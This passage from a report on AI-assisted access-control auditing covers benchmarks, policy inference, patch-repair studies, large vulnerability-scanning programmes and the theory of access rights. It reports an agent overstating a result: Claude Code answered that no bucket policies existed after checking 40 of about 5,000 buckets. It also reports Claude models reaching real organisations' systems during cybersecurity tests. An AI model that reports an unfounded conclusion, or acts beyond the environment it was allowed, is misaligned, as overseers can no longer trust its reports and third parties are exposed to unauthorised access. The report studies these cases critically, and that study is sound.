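On these four, the agents nearly matched the product on questions about a single role but fell far behind when they had to examine every role or bucket. This resembles the result for web routes, where agents did much better once someone had chosen the route for them. An exception was the question of which secrets more than one identity can read, on which Claude Code scored 0.58 and the product 0.43.

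To answer the question about buckets, Claude Code looked at 40 of roughly 5,000 and stated that no bucket policies existed. In fact, 65 buckets had a policy that granted read access to everyone, although other settings may have blocked some of that access. Claude Code disclosed its sample size, but in a separate field below the answer.

These scores exclude any escalation path that all three systems missed, so they do not measure the share of real paths each system found. Sola's researchers also designed the test, and the systems ran on different models. Hu and colleagues built 2,500 synthetic configurations that would allow a better test, since each contains at least one confirmed path. They used the configurations to train and test their own detectors, but did not try them on coding agents.

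## Finding the intended policy and comparing the code with it

FLINT needs someone to supply the intended policy, as does a solver that compares cloud permissions with a limit. According to *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs*, a web application's source code is often the only real specification of that policy. An auditor who takes the policy from the code may mistake errors in the code for intended behavior, so other sources matter.

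### Where an auditor can find the policy

| Source | What it establishes | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule | What somebody decided | It may be out of date or too vague to check |
| Documentation | What its writer believed about the system | It may describe the code as built, including its faults |
| Tests | Which answers the developers expected to particular requests | It leaves out requests that nobody thought of |
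| Data model | Which links between people and records the system stores | An owner field does not settle what other people may do |
| Checks on similar routes | What the developers usually enforce | All the routes may share one mistake |
| Owner's answer | What the owner wants in the case that the auditor describes | The owner may forget an exception or misremember the system |

*「脆弱性の“発見”はもう民主化した」 Mythos時代、Claudeでコードを保護するベストプラクティス* (2026), an article on the Japanese technology site @IT, summarises Anthropic's published advice on using Claude to secure code. Anthropic recommends giving the model the documents that a new security engineer would get on the first day, such as architecture notes, the wiki and records of past flaws. The model uses these to draft a threat model, which describes what needs protection and which people and inputs the system trusts. The model can then interview somebody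 who knows the system, an optional step that may add context missing from the code and documents.

This preparation matters because, in Anthropic's experience, false findings most often arise when a model misunderstands what a system trusts. The company's scanning service for open-source projects therefore lets maintainers specify which inputs to treat as potentially malicious, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). An owner should also read the threat model before other agents rely on it, because one wrong assumption could cause false alarms or hide flaws on every route it covers.

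Tests are more exact than documents because each one specifies a request and the response the developers expect. But a project's own tests mostly check that its features work. According to the repair study, they rarely involve the operations and roles in a given access-control flaw, so the researchers wrote a separate test for each flaw.

The data model shows who might have a claim to a record. ABSENTIA's agents used it to infer that only the account that owns an invoice should see it. Apache InLong, a platform for moving data between systems, stores a list of the users in charge of each group of data streams. An auditor could infer from this list that those users may delete the group's data sources, but not that the intended policy also lets administrators delete them.

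Comparing similar routes can fill in some of what the data model leaves out. In the token example, the renewal route searched only the caller's own tokens, and that difference points to the flaw in the deletion route. The comparison fails when every route has the same flaw, because there is no inconsistency to find. InLong once let users stop, restart or delete other people's data sources because none of those operations checked whether the caller was in charge of the group. A fourth operation, `forceDelete`, which deletes all the sources of a stream at once, also lacked this check.

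In April 2023, InLong's developers added the check to the first three operations, leaving only `forceDelete` unprotected until June 2026. The repair study found this gap because many of the patches that language models wrote for the original flaw also added a check to `forceDelete`, and it confirmed the gap with a working attack.

The owner's answer can settle what the other sources leave open, although who has the authority to give it is a separate question. The owner's code is weaker evidence of the intended policy, even just after a security fix. In March 2023, the developers of OpenEMR, a medical-records application, fixed a flaw that let any logged-in user, including receptionists, create prescriptions for any patient. The new check required a permission called `prescriptions`, but the application stored that permission as `rx`, so the check blocked physicians too. An auditor who inferred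 the policy from the repaired application's behaviour would have concluded that physicians may not prescribe. A user reported the problem in May, and the developers corrected it the next day.

### Turning one written rule into something checkable

Suppose the owner of an online shop has written down a rule for its support team. The words in bold are those that code cannot interpret without further information:

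**Support staff** may **view** **a customer's** **orders** but **change** none, except **refunds** below **a set sum** that **a manager** **approved**.

| Words | Question for the owner |
|---|---|
| Support staff | Which stored role is this, and do contractors have it? |
| View | Does this include exporting every order to a file? |
| A customer's | Any customer, or only one with an open support case? |
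| Orders | Do payment details and delivery addresses belong to the order? |
| Change | Does adding an internal note count? |
| Refunds | Is store credit a refund? |
| A set sum | How much, and does the limit apply to each refund or to the whole order? |
| A manager | Any manager, including the person who pays the refund? |
| Approved | Must the approval give the exact amount, and does it expire? |

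The grammar is ambiguous too. "That a manager approved" can describe the refunds, so that a manager has to approve each one, or the sum, so that a manager sets the limit once and support staff need no further approval. Both readings are reasonable, but they require different code.

Suppose the owner answers that support staff may view any customer's orders, that the limit is €50 in total per order, and that a manager other than the person paying must approve each refund. For support worker u, order o and amount x, the rule becomes:

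```
View o:           allowed
Refund x on o:    allowed if
                  refunded(o) + x < 50
                  and a stored approval names o and x
                  and its approver is a manager other than u
Any other change: refused
```

Here, `refunded(o)` is the amount the shop has already paid back on the order. Writing the rule this way exposes another gap. A single approval for €20 would cover two €20 refunds on the same order, because they total only €40. The program must therefore also cancel each approval after one use.

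The auditor can then turn the rule into cases that the owner can check without reading code. In this table, the order has had no earlier refunds unless the case mentions one:

| What the support worker tries to do | If a manager approves each refund | If a manager only sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| View an order | Allowed | Allowed |
| Change the delivery address | Refused | Refused |
| Refund €30 without approval | Refused | Allowed |
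| Refund €30 with approval | Allowed | Allowed |
| Refund €50 with approval | Refused | Refused |
| Refund €30 with approval, after an earlier refund of €30 | Refused | Refused |

The two readings differ only on the unapproved refund, so an auditor who asked about only the other five cases would not learn which reading the owner meant.

Suppose the refund route checks that the caller is in support and that the amount is below €50, then looks for `approved=true` in the request. A support worker can add that parameter to any request, so the code allows the unapproved refund that the owner wants refused. It also allows the second refund of €30, because it never adds up the refunds on an order.

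### Allowing too much and refusing too much

In both of those cases, the code allows something that the policy forbids, which the repair study calls under-restriction. The opposite error is over-restriction, where the code refuses something that the policy allows. A security audit looks mainly for under-restriction, but a repair has to avoid both, because a patch that refused everybody would stop every attack but also block legitimate users. The OpenEMR patch that locked out physicians was over-restrictive. Another OpenEMR patch was meant to let patients open only their own appointments. It searched the patient's list for the requested appointment and used the appointment's position as the result of the check. Positions start at 0, which the programming language treats as "false", so the check refused patients access to the first appointment in their list. The developers took nearly two years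 to correct this error.

### Having models translate the prose

A language model can draft the checkable version of a rule, but a solver cannot determine whether the model understood the original sentence.

Zheng, Chen and Hu (2025), in *AUDAGENT*, try to reduce misreadings by having several models read the same text. Their tool, AudAgent, checks whether an AI agent follows its privacy policy. It works in four steps:

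1. Several language models independently turn the privacy policy into a list. Each entry gives a type of data, when the agent collects it, what it uses the data for, who else receives it and how long the agent keeps it.
2. AudAgent matches up entries with the same meaning and decides between conflicting ones by majority vote.
3. As the agent runs, a program on the user's computer looks for personal data passing between the user, the agent and outside services.
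4. AudAgent compares what it observes with the list. A graph of related terms helps it match specific data to broader categories in the policy, such as an IP address to "location information".

Zheng and colleagues use OpenAI's privacy policy as an example. Under that policy, the company collects location information when people use its services, uses it to give more accurate answers, and may share it with hosting and customer-support firms. The retention period they give, up to 30 days, comes from a statement about chats, so the entry for location data still needs its own. A model that filled in 30 days there would be making up a rule.

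Voting helps most when the models make different mistakes. Suppose three models each read a clause correctly 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Then at least two of them are right 97.2% of the time (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1). If all three misread the same clauses, the vote is right only 90% of the time. An ambiguous phrase such as "that a manager approved" could easily lead every model to the same reading, and their agreement would then be weak evidence of what the owner meant.

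A correctly translated policy can still have gaps. Using AudAgent, Zheng and colleagues found that many privacy policies had no explicit protection for highly sensitive data such as US Social Security numbers. Many agents, including some running on Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, did not refuse to process such data with outside tools. AudAgent blocks these operations even if the agent's policy allows them, because misusing the numbers is illegal. This rule may well be right, but it comes from the researchers rather than from the policies AudAgent translated.

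### Repairing 46 real flaws

Repairing a flaw tests a model's understanding of the policy more directly, because the model has to write the missing check. The repair study collected 46 access-control flaws from six web applications, including OpenEMR, InLong and the file-storage platform Nextcloud.

Each model received a description of the flaw and the steps in the attack. A patch counted as a repair only if it stopped the attack and kept the affected feature working for authorized users. For attacks that read data, the researchers planted a unique marker in the victim's records and checked whether the attacker received it. For attacks that changed data, they inspected the database.

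Eight models first tried to repair each flaw in a single answer, working from the files that the official patch had changed. The researchers then added two simple scaffolds. One returned an error message when a patch did not fit the code, and the other let the model browse the repository and request files. They ran every configuration three times, and the table gives the averages:

| Configuration | Flaws repaired |
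|---|---|
| Eight models, one answer | 37.7% |
| The same models, with error messages | 51.2% |
| The same models, with error messages and browsing | 66.0% |
| Codex, running GPT-5.5 | 76.8% |
| Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.0% |

The first figure greatly understates what the models knew about access control. More than a third of their patches failed before the repair could be tested, mostly because of errors such as a wrong line count in the patch file. Opus 4.8 on its own repaired 30.4% of the flaws in one answer, but 75.4% with both scaffolds, close to Claude Code's result with the same model. Claude Code's results ranged from 71.7% to 84.8% between runs, so the differences among the best systems may be due to chance.

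The scaffolds did less to improve the models' understanding of the policy. The researchers checked the patches that failed a test for four kinds of error: the wrong policy, unreliable enforcement, a missed operation with the same flaw, and a check in the wrong place. The next table gives the share of all working patches (those that fitted the code and, if necessary, compiled) with each error. One patch can have several errors.

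| Error | Models with error messages | Models with error messages and browsing | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong policy | 31.6% | 18.3% | 14.3% | 11.4% |
| Unreliable enforcement | 27.2% | 11.5% | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Missed operation | 16.6% | 5.6% | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Wrong place | 9.3% | 4.4% | 3.0% | 2.3% |

The wrong policy is the most common error in every column, and access to more files reduced it least, by 42%, compared with about two-thirds for missed operations. Some policy-related mistakes disappear when a model can read the right file. For example, one patch for XWiki, a platform for building wikis, tested whether an account was marked `disabled`, but XWiki stores whether it is `active`, which was defined in a file the model had not received. Reading more files will not help if none of them contains the answer, such as whether the owner wants an exception for administrators.

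Policy errors also matter when a patch stops the attack. Of the 810 working patches that failed a test, 169 blocked the attack but broke legitimate use, and 72% of those had the wrong policy. For example, such a patch might block a manager as well as the attacker.

These figures are less firm than the repair rates. A language model labelled the errors, and three security researchers checked a sample of 108 patches. They agreed with 92.6% of its policy labels, the lowest agreement of the four kinds. The definition of a correct policy is also strict. A patch must stop the attack and preserve legitimate use, and even a small mistake about an exception makes its policy wrong. Some implementation errors may therefore also count as policy errors. Policy was still the most common error for both agents and for the average model, so it is probably the main remaining obstacle in this test.

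Auditing is harder than the task in the repair study because a model has to work out which access is wrong for every route, whereas the models in the study were given a description of the flaw that identified it. Most of the flaws in the study date from around 2022, so descriptions of them may have been in the models' training data, although the sampled patches differed substantially from the official ones.

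### Settings that cancel a written rule

A configuration file is also a written policy, usually much more precise than a sentence in a handbook. For example, an administrator might use one to require every client to present a certificate, or to refuse connections from a named host. But other settings can change what such a rule does.

*Using Claude to reduce the attack surface of code* (Rohlf, 2026) describes how Anthropic used Claude to map the code that outsiders can reach in large open-source projects, then find ways to restrict it. Across 25 projects, Claude listed more than 17,000 configuration options, 3,842 of them relevant to security, according to TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*. That is an average of about 154 security options per project. A project with that many has nearly 12,000 possible pairs of options, so it is unsurprising that developers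 do not document every pair.

Claude found 162 security-sensitive combinations of settings that the programs accepted without an error, a warning or any documentation of their joint effect. Help Net Security's *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* (2026) reports that 94 of these combinations disabled a protection. In four unrelated projects, an administrator could refuse connections from a host by name, but the rule worked only if the server looked up the name behind each incoming address. With that lookup turned off, the server compared the blocked name with the numerical address, found no match and accepted the connection.

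Another program had one setting that required clients to prove their identity with a certificate and a second that was supposed to delay the check. When both were on, the server skipped the check and accepted anyone. The two settings had conflicted for 21 years.

A mismatch between the intended policy and the code can be hard to repair, as it was in OpenSSH, a widely used program for secure remote access. Administrators could exclude an experimental signature algorithm, but the server processed a client's key before checking whether its type was allowed. OpenSSH's maintainers moved the check earlier. Claude then found that a client could get past the check by misstating the key's type, and could also reach the key-processing code through certificates. A later version closed both gaps by checking the key's actual type and the certificate's signing algorithm.

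In these cases, the intended policy is fairly easy to infer, since anyone who requires certificates wants clients without them to be rejected. Claude also checks its findings by tracing the program as it runs, which is good evidence of what the settings do. But the figures come from Anthropic's review of its own model's work, and they do not measure how many harmful combinations Claude missed or how many of the 162 the developers would consider acceptable. When a proposed restriction would change how the program behaves under non-default settings, Anthropic leaves the decision to a person.

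Anthropic found a similar mismatch in its own security testing. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic had found a fourth incident by September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in all four, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the open internet. An auditor could have learned the intended policy from those instructions, but would have had to inspect the network settings or try to connect to an outside address to find out whether the environment enforced it.

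## Confirming findings in audits of real software

After comparing the code with the intended policy, an auditor has a list of findings, any of which may be wrong. In a large application, most of even a good auditor's findings can be wrong, because sound endpoints greatly outnumber flawed ones.

### How a good auditor can be wrong most of the time

Suppose a company has 10,000 endpoints, and 1% of them have an access-control flaw. Its auditor finds 85% of the flawed endpoints but also mistakenly flags 5% of the sound ones.

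| Endpoints | Number | Share flagged | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 100 | 85% | 85 |
| Sound | 9,900 | 5% | 495 |
| All | 10,000 | 5.8% | 580 |

Only 85 of the 580 findings are real, a precision of about 15%. If a person needs half an hour to check each finding, checking them all takes 290 hours, almost 250 of them spent on false alarms.

In a test with 100 flawed endpoints and 100 repaired ones, the same auditor would produce 85 true findings and 5 false ones, a precision of 94%. Readers therefore need to know how much of the tested code was flawed to interpret a precision figure.

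Better recall would hardly improve precision. An auditor that found all 100 flaws but still raised the same number of false alarms would have a precision of 17%. For half of the findings to be real at 85% recall, the auditor could wrongly flag only about 0.86% of the sound endpoints.

A second check can help more. If it keeps 90% of the real findings and 20% of the false ones, about 77 real and 99 false findings remain, and precision rises to 44%. But if it tends to repeat the first check's mistakes and keeps 80% of the false findings, 396 of them remain and precision is only 16%. In both cases, the second check also discards eight or nine real findings.

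### Asking a model to check a finding

The weakest check is to have the same model reread the code. GitHub's security team tries to make this second reading as independent as it can. *How to scan for vulnerabilities* describes the team's workflow, in which a model first suggests flaws that a program might have, then audits each suggestion in a fresh context. The audit prompt calls the suggestions unverified and allows the model to conclude that there is no flaw.

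A fresh context removes the model's earlier reasoning, but the model still tends to make the same mistakes. The model that overlooked the token-deletion flaw, for example, missed it again when asked about it directly.

A different model is less likely to make the same mistakes, especially if its task is to refute the finding. The internet company Cloudflare uses one model to find flaws and another to judge them, according to its *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026). Before any model judges a finding, ordinary code checks that the files and functions cited in the finding exist. Cloudflare also recommends preventing the judging model from filing its own findings.

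Two models can still agree on a wrong answer when the policy isn't available to either. If nothing in the repository shows whether colleagues are meant to share invoices, the second model has to guess, as the first did. Models may also accept more findings than people do, as the checking model did with the full system's findings in the ABSENTIA study.

### Reading the code and running the attack

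A person can ask the system's owner what the policy is, or find out how the company runs the program. But people who only read the code also overlook things. Some of the false findings that reached GitHub's researchers were well supported by the code and were wrong only because of something outside it, such as a protection built into web browsers. In others, the model had missed one of several layers of authentication, a mistake the researchers thought a human auditor might also make.

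The strongest check is to run the attack on a local copy of the application with two ordinary accounts. For the invoice flaw, where invoice 102 belongs to Ben, a careful tester would make four requests:

| Request | Result if the flaw is real | Why the tester makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Ben asks for 102 | He receives it | To show that the route works and the invoice exists |
| Ana asks for 102 | She receives it | To show that nothing else in the application stops her |
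| A visitor without a login asks for 102 | The application refuses | To show that invoices are not simply public |
| Ana asks for 102 after the repair | The application refuses | To show that the repair closes the gap |

Ben's request matters most when Ana's fails. If Ben also gets an error, the tester probably set up the test incorrectly, and Ana's failure is not evidence that the route is safe.

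Memory errors, where a program reads or writes outside the memory it should use, are easier to confirm than authorization flaws. Jules Czarniak of Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, explains in *Demystifying AI Exploits* (2026) that a crash gives an agent an objective signal that an attack on memory has worked. An authorization flaw causes no crash, and the wrong person receives an ordinary reply. If the attack fails, an agent often cannot tell whether the flaw is imaginary or the request was badly formed. A malformed request can even crash an unrelated process, which the agent may mistake for success.

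Czarniak recommends that agents write a test program for each finding, and that teams discard the finding if the program fails. This saves reviewers a great deal of time, but it probably also discards real authorization flaws that the agent could not reproduce.

Even when an attack succeeds on a local copy, the developers still have to agree that the request should fail, as with the flaws that FLINT found, and the live system may have different settings. Czarniak adds that agents often produce working attacks that hardly matter, because the flawed code is unreachable or the attacker must already be an administrator.

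### GitHub's audit of 40 repositories

GitHub's workflow starts with a threat model. A language model divides the repository into components and records what each is for, where outsiders can send it input, and what an ordinary user may do. For instance, running any script a user supplies is not a flaw in a tool meant to do that. The language model then suggests likely types of flaw for each component, without looking for them yet.

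In the audit stage, the model must support every finding with files, line numbers and a realistic attack that gains the attacker something. GitHub's researchers ran this workflow on more than 40 repositories, mostly web applications with several users, using models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the model suggested | 1,003 |
| Flaws that the model judged exploitable | 139 |
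| Distinct findings after removing duplicates | 91 |
| Findings that the researchers could not reproduce | 20 |
| Findings with very little impact | 52 |
| Findings worth reporting | 19 |

Of the 91 findings, 20 were false and 19 were worth reporting. Precision is 78% if every finding that wasn't false counts as a success, but 21% if only those worth reporting count. The 21% is more informative for a team deciding whether to use the workflow, because somebody had to examine all 91 findings to identify the 19.

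Access control was the largest category, with 241 of the suggestions and 38 of the 139 flaws that the model judged exploitable. These counts were made before duplicates were removed and humans reviewed the findings, so they don't measure how often the model was right about access control.

One confirmed flaw was in Outline, a program for writing documents together. Adding a person to a document required permission to manage its users, but adding a group required only permission to edit the document. An editor who belonged to a group could therefore become an administrator by adding that group as one. The model's report listed the request to send and the checks it would pass. GitHub's researchers tried these steps on a test copy and found that they worked exactly as described. Outline's developers fixed this flaw and one other within three days.

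The model also dismissed some inconsistencies that a simpler comparison of routes would have flagged. In one application, a user who could only read a document could make an editable copy of it. The model dismissed this on the grounds that the user could already have copied and pasted the text.

Running the attack also showed the researchers when a flaw applies. In the chat application Rocket.Chat, one service started a password comparison but did not wait for the result, and the programming language treated the unfinished comparison as true, so anyone could log in with any password. The flaw affected only installations that split Rocket.Chat into separate services, so the researchers had to build that set-up to demonstrate it.

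GitHub had reported more than 80 flaws by the time it published these results. Peter Stöckli, a GitHub researcher, later said in Help Net Security's *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* that 95% of reports led to a fix. This is GitHub's own figure, and it does not measure the precision of the model's raw output, because people had already selected and reproduced the reported flaws, usually after setting aside the minor ones.

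### Results from Mandiant, Theori and GlobaLeaks

Mandiant's Agentic Vulnerability Discovery Harness, or AVDH, follows similar stages. A person reviews the threat model before the search begins. Agents then collect the permission checks around each entry point and propose possible access-control and injection flaws. Several more agents assess each proposal at a high sampling temperature, and another combines their assessments into a verdict. Finally, a consultant reproduces every finding that the agents confirm.

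Help Net Security's *Google's AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* gives Mandiant's own figures. In ten months, AVDH produced tens of thousands of findings, which had led to 12 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities), with about a dozen more awaiting disclosure. Mandiant also reports more than 100 verified, severe flaws from two days' work on a company's stolen source code.

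AVDH's precision can't be calculated from these figures. Dividing the 12 CVEs by tens of thousands would leave out confirmed flaws in clients' private code, because CVEs normally cover published software. And Mandiant does not say how many findings its consultants examined to arrive at the 100. The counts also combine access-control flaws with injection flaws.

The security company Theori had AI coding agents build 28 applications, then scanned them with its own product. According to Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app*, the scans returned 8,827 detections. Theori merged the duplicates and tried to build a working attack for each remaining detection, which left 434 findings, or about 16 per application.

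Many of the other 95% were repeats rather than false alarms, and some may have been real flaws for which Theori's system found no working attack. Access-control flaws like the invoice one made up 11% of the findings in the small applications and 28% in a large content-management system that the agents had rewritten. The higher share fits Theori's explanation that a check on one route is easy to write, but a rule that covers hundreds of endpoints usually has gaps. However, the comparison includes only one large application and relies on the company's own tests.

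*What an LLM Can Find* (Paganini, 2026) describes an audit of GlobaLeaks, a whistleblowing platform that had already had six professional audits in 13 years. Reviewers sorted the new findings into 110 records: 29 confirmed vulnerabilities, 12 ways to make the service unavailable, 42 suggestions for hardening it and 27 findings that proved not to be flaws. The problems included weak boundaries between organisations that share an installation, and ways to turn a stolen session into control of the account.

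The models cost about $3,140 to run. The reported cost of $77 per confirmed finding is correct only if the 12 availability problems are counted along with the 29 vulnerabilities ($3,140 / 41 ≈ $77). For the vulnerabilities alone, the cost is $108 each. Neither figure includes the reviewers' time. The 110 records came from what the project called a much larger heap of plausible noise, so the 27 rejected records don't show how many false findings people had to read.

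### Two large programmes for open-source software

Anthropic and OpenAI each began a much larger effort in 2026. In April, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos models so they can look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself. In June, OpenAI started Patch the Planet with the security firm Trail of Bits, whose engineers use OpenAI's models and work directly with each project's maintainers.

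Anthropic (2026) publishes its counts on a dashboard, and Trail of Bits keeps a running total in Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers*. All of these are the programmes' own figures, from early November 2026:

| Count | Anthropic's scanning | OpenAI and Trail of Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 680 with reported findings | 72 under review |
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 | No figure |
| Candidates that outside firms or engineers reviewed | 6,376 | No figure |
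| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | 2,055, by the engineers who reported them |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 2,055 |
| Fixed | 629 | 472 |

Six outside firms review Anthropic's candidates by reproducing each one and assessing its severity. They confirmed 94.2% of those they examined, far above the 15% in the arithmetic example. However, the firms review the candidates that look most serious first, so the rate may not hold for the 31,590 they have not reviewed.

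The rate also excludes most of the reports that maintainers received. Of the 5,087 reports, 1,862 came through the outside firms. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly to maintainers, some of whom had asked for unchecked findings, and warns that these reports may include false positives.

A finding can also be real but less serious than the model rated it. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* reports that, as of May, reviewers had examined 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 as real (91%), but agreed that the severity was high or critical for only 1,094 (62%).

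In OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), Trail of Bits engineers review every security issue before a maintainer sees it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models produce many false positives but gives no number, so outsiders cannot calculate the models' precision. Of the 2,055 issues, maintainers had merged patches for 472, another 207 had patches that maintainers had not yet accepted, and 1,376 still had no patch.

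Neither programme provides much evidence about authorization. Anthropic lists about 95 published CVEs from its scanning, and roughly two-thirds are memory errors. It labels only two as broken authorization. One let people change or delete work in another part of a Temporal workflow cluster, and the other gave a key for one Gitea repository access to data in another. OpenAI's main examples are flaws in operating systems and browsers, again mostly memory errors. Trail of Bits reported an authorization gap in an old python.org interface, but it does not count such flaws separately.

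### The dispute over Anthropic's numbers

In November, the security company VulnCheck published a harsh assessment of Glasswing, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck compares 217 fixes with 37,966 findings and points to 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. The company also questions how the confirmation rate could have risen to 94.2% with so many duplicates.

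Comparing the number of fixes with the 37,966 candidates is unfair, because most of those candidates have never reached a maintainer who could fix them. The number of fixes is also in doubt, because VulnCheck took its figure of 217 from Anthropic's ledger, a list of individual findings, while the dashboard gives 629. The ledger also contains 4,866 reported findings without a fix, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Adding the 217 gives 5,083, close to the dashboard's total of 5,087 reports. The two records therefore nearly match on the number of findings Anthropic reported, but differ on the number that maintainers have fixed.

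The ledger and the dashboard already differed in September, when Patrick Garrity, who wrote both of VulnCheck's assessments, found 202 fixes in the ledger and 421 on the dashboard (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). Maintainers have fixed about 12% of the reported findings by the dashboard's count and 4% by the ledger's. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German review of the dispute, also concludes that VulnCheck's criticism is partly valid and partly based on a reading that Anthropic's figures do not support.

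The confirmation rate in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. It therefore measures how often reviewers found a real bug, and it can rise even if the number of distinct, useful findings does not. In November, Anthropic lowered its total of reported findings after discovering that many were duplicates of its other findings.

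Anthropic attributes the slow progress mainly to a shortage of people. In October it said it was limited by how many findings people could validate, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In May it had said the number of patches was small because the 90 days its policy normally allows for a fix had barely begun and because it was probably missing some patches in its count, SecurityWeek reported. The 90-day period can't explain why findings that Anthropic reported before August are still unfixed. It may explain many of the later ones, since more than half of the reported findings entered the ledger after early September. However, Anthropic updates the ledger in batches and may have sent some of those reports earlier.

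VulnCheck also notes that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic. This is weak evidence that the flaws were unimportant, because the programme is meant to find them before attackers do.

Outsiders still have to trust Anthropic about most of the findings. The security expert Bruce Schneier objected to this in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, June 2026). The ledger is a partial remedy. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the full description, and releases the description once the time for a fix has passed. Anyone can then recalculate the hash to check that Anthropic has not changed the description, though a match does not prove that the flaw is real.

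Even this check is impossible for the largest count Anthropic has published. Its partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The count comes from a survey of those partners, many of which fix their own software privately.

### What the reports cost maintainers

In many open-source projects, a few maintainers, often volunteers, do the final check. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. He had assessed 34 by early November and judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and that six were real but of low severity.

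Curl's maintainer rejected 56% of the reports he assessed, whereas Anthropic's outside firms rejected 5.8% of theirs. Part of the difference arises because the firms count a real bug as valid even if it falls outside what the project promises to protect against, but a maintainer may reject the same report for that reason. Curl is also one of the most closely studied programs, so its results may not represent other projects.

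Inflated severity ratings make it harder for maintainers to decide what to read first. Among findings for which the ledger gave both Claude's rating and the maintainer's, Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers had rated 51.3% that way. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes the same tendency in the models the company's engineers use, which rate everything as critical unless given other criteria.

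Trail of Bits considers duplicates the easiest part of the problem, because even a simple tool can compare the lines of code cited in a new report with those cited in open ones. Identifying false positives and judging severity require knowledge of the project. The cryptography library pyca/cryptography has a document describing what the library does and does not protect against, and giving the models that document sharply reduced false findings. One maintainer in the programme said that other AI-written reports are usually right about the bug but almost always wrong about the project's security model.

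The number of reports is growing quickly. The research institute Epoch AI found that the number of high- and critical-severity CVEs published in June 2026 was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Anthropic announced Mythos. Techzine reports that some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send its findings more slowly. Anthropic has since released a scanner that lets maintainers request findings and check them themselves. VulnCheck criticises this approach for shifting the work of validation onto maintainers.

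Maintainers have much less work to do when somebody has already checked a report. Trail of Bits privately sent a group of confirmed flaws to the maintainers of aiohttp, a Python library for web requests, who wrote and merged all eight fixes within hours. GitHub's researchers also reproduce each flaw themselves, attach the working attack to the report and help to test the fix. This takes time for every report, and an auditor with 30,000 unreviewed candidate flaws has to find people to do it.

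## What an audit that finds nothing can establish

A reviewer can test a finding by running the attack, but an empty report gives the reviewer nothing to run. Suppose the invoicing application has grown to 220 routes, and an agent audits it and reports no flaws. Its owner could draw three conclusions of very different strength:

| Conclusion | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The agent reported no defect | The agent's output |
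| The code that the agent examined has no defect | A record of which routes it read, the right policy for each, and either a proof or a measured miss rate |
| The running system has no defect | The same evidence for every route, and proof that the system runs this code with known settings and permissions |

People easily infer the claim in the bottom row from the one in the top row. Two famous theorems rule out much less than people sometimes think, and they do not prove that nobody can establish more than the top row.

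### What the theorems rule out

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes access control as a table. Each row is a user or program, each column is an object such as a file, and each cell lists the rights that the user or program has over the object. A fixed set of commands changes the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or removes rights, or creates or destroys users and objects. For example, one command might let a file's owner give another user the right to read it. A right leaks if some sequence of commands can put it in a cell that did not contain it before.

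No algorithm can correctly determine, for every possible set of commands and starting table, whether a given right can leak. The proof uses rights to imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer with an unlimited tape. Each row of the table represents one square of the tape, and the commands move the machine along it. One particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can predict whether that will happen for every machine.

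The proof requires commands that can keep creating new rows, because the machine's tape must be unlimited. Without such commands, the table has a fixed size and an algorithm can always find the answer, though it may take impractically long. Some restricted systems are much easier to check. *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, notes that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented one that same year, and that an algorithm can decide its security in time proportional to its size.

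An auditor can also settle for a cautious approximation. Suppose Ana may prepare a payment. One command makes her an approver but removes her right to prepare, and another lets anyone with both rights pay the money out. The approximation ignores every removal:

| Step | Ana's rights under the real commands | Ana's rights if removals are ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Start | prepare | prepare |
| Ana becomes an approver | approve | prepare, approve |
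| Ana tries to pay | approve (the command refuses) | prepare, approve, pay |

If nobody can create new users or payments, this calculation must end, because rights only accumulate and the table has a limited number of cells. It also never misses a right that Ana could gain, because the commands check only that rights are present, so having extra ones never stops her. If "pay" had not appeared in the last column, the auditor could have been certain that Ana cannot get it. Here it did appear, but the alarm is false. Harrison and colleagues hoped that somebody would find a one-sided test like this for a wide class of realistic systems, but thought it would be very difficult.

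Under the 1976 definition, a right also leaks if somebody removes it and later restores it. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found that one of the original proofs missed this case because it ignored removals. They repaired the proof and showed that the general problem remains undecidable even if only rights absent from the cell at the start can leak into it, as in Ana's case.

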